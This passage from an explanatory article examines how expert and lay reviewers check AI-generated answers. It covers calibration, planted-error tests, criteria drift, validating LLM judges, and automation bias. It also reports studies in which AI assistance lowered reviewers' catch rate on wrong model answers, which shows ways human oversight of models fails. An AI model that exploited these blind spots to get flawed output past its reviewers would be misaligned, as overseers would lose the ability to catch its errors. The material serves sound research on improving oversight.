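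When qualified reviewers still disagree, a third reviewer or a senior expert usually adjudicates. An organisation should calculate agreement before this step, since adjudication replaces the disagreements with a single verdict. *KnowVis* (2026), which had people rate generated images, reports an alpha of 0.717 from the initial independent ratings. All three raters gave the same score in only 57% of cases, which the final labels alone would not show.

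Rechecking means putting old answers back into the queue without telling the reviewers. One repeated answer is not enough, as the Duke study showed. If the random errors are independent, the smallest detectable change is divided by the square root of the number of repeated answers. With 20 of them, it would fall from 4.4 points to about one.

It is less clear that training makes reviewers better at finding faults. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers for medical journals. Workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback had no measurable effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds grew more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate.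 Some still rewarded length and apparent effort over factual accuracy. Neither study tested the whole procedure described here, but their results are a reason to measure its effect.

### Whole answers and single sentences

CQA-Eval, an experiment by Bologna and colleagues, shows how much the rating format can change the effect of calibration. The 100 questions came from patients who used K Health, an online clinic. The six physicians who rated the answers were freelancers with 3 to 15 years of patient care, chosen partly through two pilots in which they had to explain any large disagreements. They used a codebook of definitions and examples. Three physicians judged each answer, and all six alternated between rating whole answers and rating up to six sampled sentences, so that practice would not favour one format.

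| Quality | Agreement, whole answer | Agreement, sentences | Self-agreement, whole answer | Self-agreement, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 | 86% | 64% |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 | 47% | 67% |

Agreement here is Randolph's kappa. The sentence column has two values because the researchers scored sentence ratings in two ways. They compared the ratings directly on a three-point scale, and they also combined them into a verdict on each answer, counting the answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect. Self-agreement is how often a physician gave the same rating to the same answer at the beginning and end of the study.

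Bologna and colleagues recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. However, rating sentences pushed the correctness scores close to the maximum, and Randolph's kappa tends to rise when nearly all ratings are the same. The physicians may therefore have agreed more on correctness without getting any better at finding the same errors.

For risks, the self-agreement figures suggest that discussion between physicians would not have been enough. When physicians rated whole answers a second time, they repeated their own judgement in only 47% of cases, which limits how far they could agree with each other, although each physician re-rated only six answers. To decide whether an answer leaves out a risk, a reviewer has to imagine what it should have contained. A checklist of risks to look for, which Bologna and colleagues suggest trying, would remove some of that work.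 Most of the 14 comparable studies that Bologna and colleagues examined did not report agreement, and only one released its ratings, so few can be scrutinised in this way.

### Planted errors

Reviewers on a calibrated panel can agree closely and still miss the same faults. An organisation can test for this by planting errors, because it then knows which answers are faulty. If a reviewer flags 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, although with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The test must also include answers known to be sound, since a reviewer who flags everything would catch all 20.

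Medical journals have used this method on their own reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 reviewers received three published trial reports, each with nine major errors added, and found 2.6 errors per report on average. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and the average number of errors found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. These reviewers were judging research papers, so their catch rate of about 30% is not an estimate for doctors who check chatbot replies, but it does show that an expert's approval can mean little when nobody has measured what experts miss.

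*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review papers, but much of its more refined design would also work for human reviewers. Each paper has one clean copy, used to measure false alarms, and three copies with planted errors. The errors cover mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues, and each type appears once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. The results can therefore show whether a reviewer misses only subtle errors or misses a whole type. People would remember a paper they had already seen, so its copies would need to go to different reviewers.

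Missing information can be harder to catch than other faults because there is nothing on the page to mark. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the scores could overstate the accuracy of systems that flag many problems.

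Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Someone also has to recognise a fault before planting it. If none of the test's designers notice when an answer plays down a woman's pain, the test won't include such an answer, and a reviewer could catch every planted error but miss all the biased answers. In a live service, the organisation must also stop planted errors from reaching users when the reviewer misses them.

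### When reading answers changes the criteria

The procedure so far assumes that an organisation can decide what it wants before it reads many answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) challenged this assumption and named the problem "criteria drift". In its study, nine people with coding expertise used the tool EvalGen to build automatic checks for an LLM that picked out names from tweets. They graded some of the LLM's outputs as good or bad so that EvalGen could select checks that matched their grades.

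The nine participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were by grading, and the criteria changed along the way. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant gave bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

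Criteria drift differs from drift in severity, where the rubric stays the same and a reviewer applies it more or less strictly. Criteria drift can improve a rubric. A teacher who discovers a common mistake halfway through a pile of essays is right to change the marking scheme, but must then re-mark the first half. Likewise, an organisation that changes its rubric for generated answers in June has to rescore some of January's answers before it can compare the two months.

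The study suggests, but does not establish, that criteria may never settle, since participants were adapting to what this particular model produced, and a new model would produce something else. But the sessions were short, and the participants were inventing criteria for an unfamiliar task, whereas a pharmacist who checks doses has a standard that long predates the chatbot. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and lay users paid less attention to some of their original themes once they saw real outputs. It raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were reacting to the examples they happened to see. One way to find out would be to try the revised rubric on a fresh set of answers. The Duke researchers' findings give some grounds for optimism about experienced people, whose relative weighting of qualities such as originality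 and clarity stayed stable even though their scores did not.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Calibration is meant to reduce disagreement among reviewers. The traditional argument is that each answer has one correct label, which a majority vote or an expert can recover from imperfect ratings. This seems right for many expert tasks, such as checking a drug's maximum dose, where two pharmacists who disagree should look it up.

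Critics reply that some disagreement reflects real differences between people. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the argument to Aroyo and Welty, who held that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the material rather than careless raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persists even as researchers collect more ratings, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out. Raters' beliefs and identities can also affect whether they judge language offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites work suggesting that a majority can be systematically wrong about a statement targeting a group that is a minority among the raters.

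*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, goes further and describes majority voting as a site of discrimination that typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. This is a serious objection to voting on whether a comment is demeaning, but a weak one to voting on a drug dose. The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, offer a way to deal with both kinds of disagreement. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled as safe or unsafe, and fitted simple rules to each person's labels to work out what that person was reacting to. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others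 had run into a gap in the instructions, which did not specify whether a chatbot may change the subject when it should perhaps refuse.

A third kind of disagreement was between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most demographic groups, the fitted rules identified replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had accepted.

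Misunderstandings call for training, gaps call for a clearer rubric, and differences in values call for a decision about whose judgement should count. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are hard to separate, because filling a gap in the rubric often means choosing between values. They also don't claim that age or education caused the differences. For expert review, it is sensible to rule out misunderstandings and gaps before attributing a disagreement to values, and to keep the individual ratings. If two trained doctors still disagree about how bluntly a reply should describe a poor prognosis, a third doctor's vote will produce a label, but it won't show that either of the first two was mistaken.

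### One trusted expert or a panel

Some practitioners avoid the need to calibrate reviewers by having one person set the standard. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of an online guide to evaluating LLM products, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who can take advice but decides what counts as a good answer. This is quick and prevents conflicting labels. A company that needs five experts to judge one conversation may be trying to do too much with one product. According to the guide, larger organisations may still need several annotators, for example if they work across different cultures.

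The case for using one expert is strongest early on, when the criteria are still changing and somebody has to write them down. But with only one expert, nobody else is there to notice mistakes. If the severe reviewer in the table were the only reviewer, her scores would be the standard, and the problems she overlooks would stay in the product. This matters most for social bias, where what a reviewer notices may depend on experience.

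A panel can expose these problems and average out some of the inconsistency, but it costs more and needs someone to resolve disputes. Alternatively, one expert can be responsible for the rubric while a second person, preferably with a different background, independently rates a sample. An expert who works alone should still be measured, and can take a test with planted errors and rate old answers again.

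### Checking an LLM judge against experts

An organisation that wants an LLM judge to extend its experts' work has to calibrate the judge too. Experts label a set of answers, the judge labels the same set, and the organisation compares the results. It can then change the judge's instructions and repeat the comparison. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, does this until agreement with expert labels stops improving or reaches a set threshold.

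The final test needs answers that played no part in the revisions. ShiJianBench revised its judge's instructions using 300 adjudicated conversations and then measured agreement on the same 300, obtaining 0.89 for logic and 0.70 for realism. These figures probably overstate how well the judge would do on new conversations. NewsBench checks its judge on held-out examples, which is better, but those examples gradually stop being an independent test if a team keeps revising the instructions in response to them.

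In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and collected answers from four models. Six medical experts each marked 200 answers as correct or incorrect, with the official answer in view. Each expert's set included 15 control items for comparing the experts. The team removed the labels of one expert, who was an outlier. On the control items, the remaining experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.921. Across the 743 other usable answers, Cohen's kappa between the experts and the judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 0.649.

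A kappa of 0.649 is "substantial" agreement by a common convention, but the judge accepted 270 answers and the experts only 220. Together, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts had rejected, nearly a third of those it passed, and rejected about 33 that they had accepted. A senior physician who examined 74 of the disagreements found, among other things, invented medical terms and errors in unnecessary extra content. The judge relied more on overlap with the official answer and often missed faults outside it.

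The experts' own figure of 0.921 also calls for some caution, because it rests on 15 items and removing the person who agreed least will raise agreement whether or not that person was wrong. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) handled a similar case more convincingly. A separate team could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with others. The team excluded one person, and the paper reports that restoring that person's reviews would have changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

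A judge may do better with more specific questions. In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from Thomson Reuters, the judge checks which claims in a legal answer are supported by the expert's reference answer, and how many of the required points the legal answer covers. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 when a judge gave a single overall score. However, correlation doesn't measure how harsh or lenient a judge is. A judge that gave every answer one point too many could still have a correlation of 1, so an organisation that uses a pass mark needs to compare the scores themselves.

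The choice of human reference also changes the result. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that Krippendorff's alpha between LLMs and people rose by an average of 0.08 when the researchers compared the LLMs with the majority vote of three people instead of with each person separately, even though the LLMs' labels were the same. The majority vote may have excluded a defensible minority view.

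*AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator, has a related limitation. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, an LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The test also becomes easier to pass as people disagree more. An LLM that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below that level. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

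## Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers who share a clear rubric can still approve a wrong answer. Some don't know enough to recognise the fault. Others would have got the question right on their own but were swayed by the model's answer. The first group needs better reference material or a more specialised colleague, while the second had the knowledge but didn't use it, so they need a different way of working.

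A draft can mislead a knowledgeable reviewer in several ways. In automation bias, the reviewer accepts an answer because it came from a machine. Researchers first described this in aviation and later found it in the use of clinical decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Fluent, assured prose might make the problem worse, but the review identified no study that tested this directly. Anchoring can happen whether or not the draft came from a machine. People who see a figure before making an estimate tend to end up near it, and a reviewer who starts from a draft may change too little. Confirmation bias is a general inclination to favour information that fits existing beliefs and undervalue information that doesn't, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Confirmation bias*.

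Suppose a drafted reply tells a patient to take a tablet four times a day when the correct number is three, and a pharmacist approves it. The organisation sees the same approved reply whatever the reason for her mistake. She may have trusted the software because it is usually right (automation bias), or started from four and decided it was close enough (anchoring). She may have looked the drug up and noticed only the passage about the few patients who do take it four times a day (confirmation bias). Or she may not have known the dose.

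### Separating bias from lack of knowledge

To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to know what reviewers would have answered without seeing the draft. The experimenter can ask the same people before and after they see it, or randomly assign half the reviewers to work unaided. Suppose unaided reviewers answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, and reviewers who first see a wrong answer get 40% right. Seeing the wrong answer then lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, and lack of knowledge better explains the 30% that unaided reviewers also got wrong.

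To separate automation bias from anchoring, an experimenter can give two groups the same wrong draft, telling one group that software wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If both groups accept it equally often, deference to software can't be the reason. If the group told that software wrote it accepts it more often, the difference is automation bias.

People show confirmation bias when they look for evidence. Those who weigh the evidence fairly should, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer. In one of the two studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched them online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and half of them also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This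 result is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't prove it, because misleading web pages could have contributed.

Accepting a machine's answer can also be reasonable. The other study by Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants questions with two possible answers, chosen so that the model was right 75% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about such a question will be right half the time by guessing and three quarters of the time by copying the model. Copying the model can therefore improve a reviewer's score, but a reviewer who always does it has a catch rate of zero.

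Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the result of an earlier, more optimistic experiment, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This suggests that part of the benefit came from participants answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they didn't, and that they rarely questioned the model successfully.

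Reviewers' lack of knowledge is easiest to see when no machine has offered an opinion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos before seeing an LLM judge's scores. A video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the background to judge it. The LLM judge found the mistake. Changing the order or layout of the review would not have helped these raters find it on their own.

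### Physicians who received flawed advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested review in a setting close to everyday use. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Fatigue from a long day is an unlikely explanation, since they had only 18 messages to review.

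Epocrates reports that seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, but 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with the error. So between four and eight physicians edited each draft without dealing adequately with its error. Because they changed the text, their failure looks more like anchoring than approval without reading. An organisation therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked for errors.

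Physicians in the simulation caught about one third of the errors, but the results don't show why they missed the rest. No physicians wrote replies from scratch, so it's possible that some would have made the same mistakes unaided.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered error-free recommendations for all six cases, while the other was offered recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment,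 the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was presumably larger still.

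The trial attributes the gap to automation bias, but it had no group without advice. Suppose that on the three altered cases physicians scored 85% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice. If they would have scored 75% unaided, then 13 points of the gap are harm from the flawed advice, and the other 10 are help from the sound advice, which only the control group received. If they would have scored 62% unaided, the flawed advice did no harm, and the physicians didn't know the answers. The trial establishes that the quality of the advice matters a great deal, even to doctors trained in AI, but not how much of their own knowledge they set aside.

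*Augmentation or erosion?* regards a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The experiment has a similar limitation but showed a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

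Lack of knowledge poorly explains most of the fall, because trained radiologists would hardly do that badly on their own. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists were responding to a suggested category, however, and a written explanation could have a larger or smaller effect.

### More help, fewer corrections

The largest set of judgements on this question, 35,613 from 416 people, comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 3,957 questions with known answers, on subjects including factual claims, cultural knowledge and whether a robot's plan was safe. At least three people answered each question without help, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer counted as the group's.

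One kind of assistance gave raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The order was random, and raters couldn't see which candidate the model preferred or how confident it was. Shi and colleagues then separated the questions that Sonnet had answered correctly on its own from those it had got wrong. Scaled to 1,000 questions, their percentages give these counts:

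| | Sonnet wrong | Sonnet right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 347 | 653 | 1,000 |
| Raters correct without help | 127 (36.7%) | 498 (76.3%) | 625 (62.5%) |
| Raters correct with help | 71 (20.6%) | 546 (83.6%) | 617 (61.7%) |
| Change | −56 | +48 | −8 |

Raters' overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because their gains on questions that Sonnet got right offset most of their losses on questions it got wrong. Their accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered the total by 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% that Sonnet got right, which raised the total by 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points.

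When an organisation uses people to check a model, reviewers improve the result only where the model is wrong, because agreeing with a correct answer changes nothing. The accuracy that raters lose on questions the model gets wrong therefore matters more than the accuracy they gain on the rest. Of the 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters answered 127 correctly without help and 71 with help, a 44% drop.

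In the other kind of assistance, Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, leaving the raters to edit its answers and complete the rest. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that drop. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

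The robot plans give a catch rate in the strict sense, the share of unsafe plans that raters recognised. It was 89.7% without help, 84.9% with help from Gemini and 81.2% with candidate answers from Sonnet. With Sonnet, raters therefore missed 18.8% of unsafe plans, up from 10.3% without help. Assisted raters also recognised more of the safe plans, so they raised fewer false alarms. One would expect both changes if assistance made people more willing to approve plans in general.

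Deference to a stated verdict can't fully explain why reviewers accept wrong answers. In one set of questions, raters had to work out which of two replies a person had preferred. When Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong but its list of candidates included the correct answer, only 16% of the raters who chose from the list picked the correct one, well below chance. The raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so either its rationales persuaded them or they were already inclined towards the same mistake.

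Shi and colleagues don't claim that assistance caused the changes. The groups may have differed in ability or effort, because the conditions were run as separate studies and there is no record of random assignment. Shi and colleagues also compared the raters with answers the models gave on their own, which weren't always the answers the raters saw. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it was tested alone but not when it assisted people, and raters' accuracy with its help fell by 26.3 points. The raters came from an online recruitment platform and weren't selected for expertise in the subjects they judged.

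The comparison also depended on panel size. At first, some unassisted panels were more than twice as large as the assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this difference reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the extra ratings. The fall in corrections is more convincing than any single figure, because it appeared with two models and two quite different forms of help.

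### Where raters knew less than the model

Assistance was far more useful on 120 questions about bias and fairness, which Shi and colleagues built from legislation and medical sources to test whether people know when groups should be treated differently. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Unaided raters had often been wrong where the models were right, so their main obstacle was probably not knowing the rules, which the models could supply.

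Only 13 people answered these questions unaided, which makes the size of the gain uncertain. The questions also tested knowledge of rules, so the result doesn't show that assistance would help a reviewer notice a belittling remark in a patient letter.

The 30-point gain on these 120 questions, which make up 3% of the total, adds about 0.9 points to accuracy on the whole set. Without these questions, help from Sonnet would have lowered accuracy by roughly 1.8 points rather than the published 0.8. Whether assistance helps on average therefore depends on the mix of questions, especially how many the reviewers couldn't have answered alone.

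### Trials in which assistance reduced errors

Experts have done better with AI than without it in some demanding tasks. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and one of them, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. They found important omissions in 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones.

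The cardiologists also reported clinically significant hallucinations (content that the records did not support) in seven of AMIE's assessments, or 6.5%. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the scan report, and corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. Seven is a minimum because, as in the school tutoring trial, nobody looked for the errors that reviewers had missed. The trial is therefore weak evidence for O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, though it is good evidence that AMIE reduced errors overall.

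*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) measured over-reliance more directly. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant hasn't responded. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes checking each debt claim against more than a dozen legal requirements before such a ruling. The researchers trained 66 law students to do these checks and gave each of them 12 cases. A randomly chosen half of the students had an AI assistant that judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the filings.

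Students with the assistant judged requirements 6.0% more accurately (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search through many pages. For instance, errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%.

Worledge and colleagues compared the assisted students with others who had judged the same cases unaided. For most requirements, there were a few cases in which assisted students followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students had judged correctly, but the assisted students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes. With assistance, the share of the 18 claims for more money than the original complaint allowed that students rejected rose from 61% to 94%. The share of cases with faulty evidence about the debtor's address that they rejected fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of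 one case.

The assistant's accuracy partly explains this success. It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so there were many more chances to gain from good advice than to lose from bad. By comparison, Sonnet was wrong on more than a third of the questions that Shi and colleagues used.

The task probably mattered too. A student can check a payment date in seconds if the assistant quotes the page it came from, but quotations don't help a reviewer notice that a patient message leaves out a warning. But all the recommendations students received came with quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations contributed.

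### Warnings and judging first

Telling people that a system makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was sometimes wrong. None of these experiments included a group without the training or warning, so either may have reduced over-reliance, but plenty remained.

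A more demanding remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. In *EduPanel*, raters scored 12 videos on ten qualities, then saw the LLM judge's scores and reasons, with instructions to verify them rather than copy them. The raters didn't know that Dong and colleagues had altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

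These errors were in an LLM judge's scores, so the catch rate may not carry over to errors in generated answers. The study also had no group that saw the LLM's scores first, so we can't tell whether judging before seeing them raised the catch rate.

Judging first did limit the damage from errors that raters missed. The planted errors could have misled raters in 312 cases, but raters changed their own score in only 21% of them, so at most about 66 scores moved towards the false one. An organisation could also compare the two sets of scores itself and send any case with a large gap to another reviewer. This would flag a disagreement even if the original reviewer later accepted the model's view.

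The same independence is a disadvantage when the model is right. Raters revised only 17% of their scores when the LLM's scores were sound. Many of those scores needed no change, but people can also become anchored to their own first opinion. Their average error on the unaltered items fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the LLM's scores. Part of that improvement may reflect the reference scores, because the researcher who settled them had seen the LLM's comments. The improvement was 0.10 points or less when measured against a consensus of the raters' original scores.

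Recording a first judgement also shows who changed their mind. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. If the chatbot had given wrong advice, the same records would have shown which students switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one and which had been wrong from the start.

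In services that use drafts to save time, having reviewers write a full answer first would remove most of the benefit. A reviewer could instead note the few facts that matter most, such as the dose or a filing deadline, before opening the draft. This would probably help more with errors in those facts than with misplaced emphasis or a missing warning that the reviewer hadn't thought of.

### Evidence and confidence signals

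Another approach is to show reviewers the evidence but not the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. When they also saw the verdict, they relied on it too much.

This may help explain why the results differ from those of Recchia and colleagues, where evidence from online research made people more confident in wrong answers. Those participants had read the model's answer before they started looking. The two studies used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that evidence is most useful before a reviewer has an answer in mind. For a drafted letter, that would mean showing reviewers the source documents before the draft.

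Reviewers can also read arguments for more than one answer. Recchia and colleagues studied questions with two possible answers and had half of the participants read the model's arguments for both before talking to it. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but produced no overall advantage. This approach could still suit a review meant mainly to catch errors, if the organisation can tolerate more doubt about sound answers.

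Confidence signals are meant to direct attention to the answers that most need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

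This is the strongest evidence here for a remedy, because the trial was randomised and compared physicians with and without the signals. But it tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. A higher score over six cases could also come from rejecting bad advice, accepting good advice more readily, or both.

The deliberate errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it is. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's advice, so the other LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. But models share many of the mistakes they make on their own. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. If all three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and the physician would have one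 more reason to accept the wrong answer.

A model's own confidence is also an imperfect guide. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to use such signals to choose between the model's answer and the raters'. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and method, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The raters did correct some of Sonnet's errors, but neither the model's confidence nor the raters' own was a reliable guide to which corrections to trust.

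## Fatigue, workload and rare errors

A reviewer who knows the subject and doesn't defer to the machine can still pass a wrong answer because she is tired, has too little time, or has stopped expecting faults. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws on factories and aircraft, is the classic account of work in which automation does the routine task and a person watches for its rare failures. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

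The half-hour figure may not apply to text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A drafted letter also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

### A thousand answers a day

Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers a day and 2% are faulty. Its reviewers catch 60% of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. They catch 12 of the 20 faulty answers, release the other 8, and flag 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about four out of five flags are false. At three minutes per answer, review takes 50 hours, or just over four hours for each fault caught. If seven people share the work, each reads about 143 answers a day and sees a faulty one roughly every two and a half hours.

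A better model would make the job more monotonous. If only 0.5% of answers were faulty, reviewers would still need 50 hours to read them all, but would catch just three faults, or about one every 17 hours. This assumes they still catch 60% of faults, which may not hold when faults are so rare.

### Telling the causes apart

The eight released faults look the same in the log whether the reviewer was tired, rushed or not expecting faults, but each cause should produce a different pattern over many answers.

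| Cause | Pattern in the catch rate | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Falls during a session and recovers after a break | Put answers in random order and compare early with late |
| Too little time | Low from the start, and rises with more minutes per answer | Vary the time allowed at random |
| Rarity | Falls when faults become scarcer, at any point in the session, while false alarms also fall | Vary the share of faulty answers |

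Random assignment matters for time because reviewers tend to spend longer on difficult answers. Without it, slow reviews could appear to cause errors.

False alarms, or flags on sound answers, can help show whether a reviewer is missing faults because they are rare or because she is tired. In signal detection theory, a reviewer flags an answer when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she expects few faults, she raises the threshold, so she misses more faults but also flags fewer sound answers. In the standard version of the theory, raising the threshold enough to cut the catch rate from 60% to 40% would also cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%. The service would then flag 15 sound answers a day instead of 49. If tiredness made faulty and sound answers harder to tell apart, the catch rate could fall without this drop in false alarms.

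These tests need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% between the two halves of a session, an organisation needs about 390 known faults in each half. The service in the example would take 39 days to produce that many. Planted errors would speed this up, but they would also make faults less rare, which could hide the effect of rarity. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate because its operators would stop trusting it.

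### Position in the session

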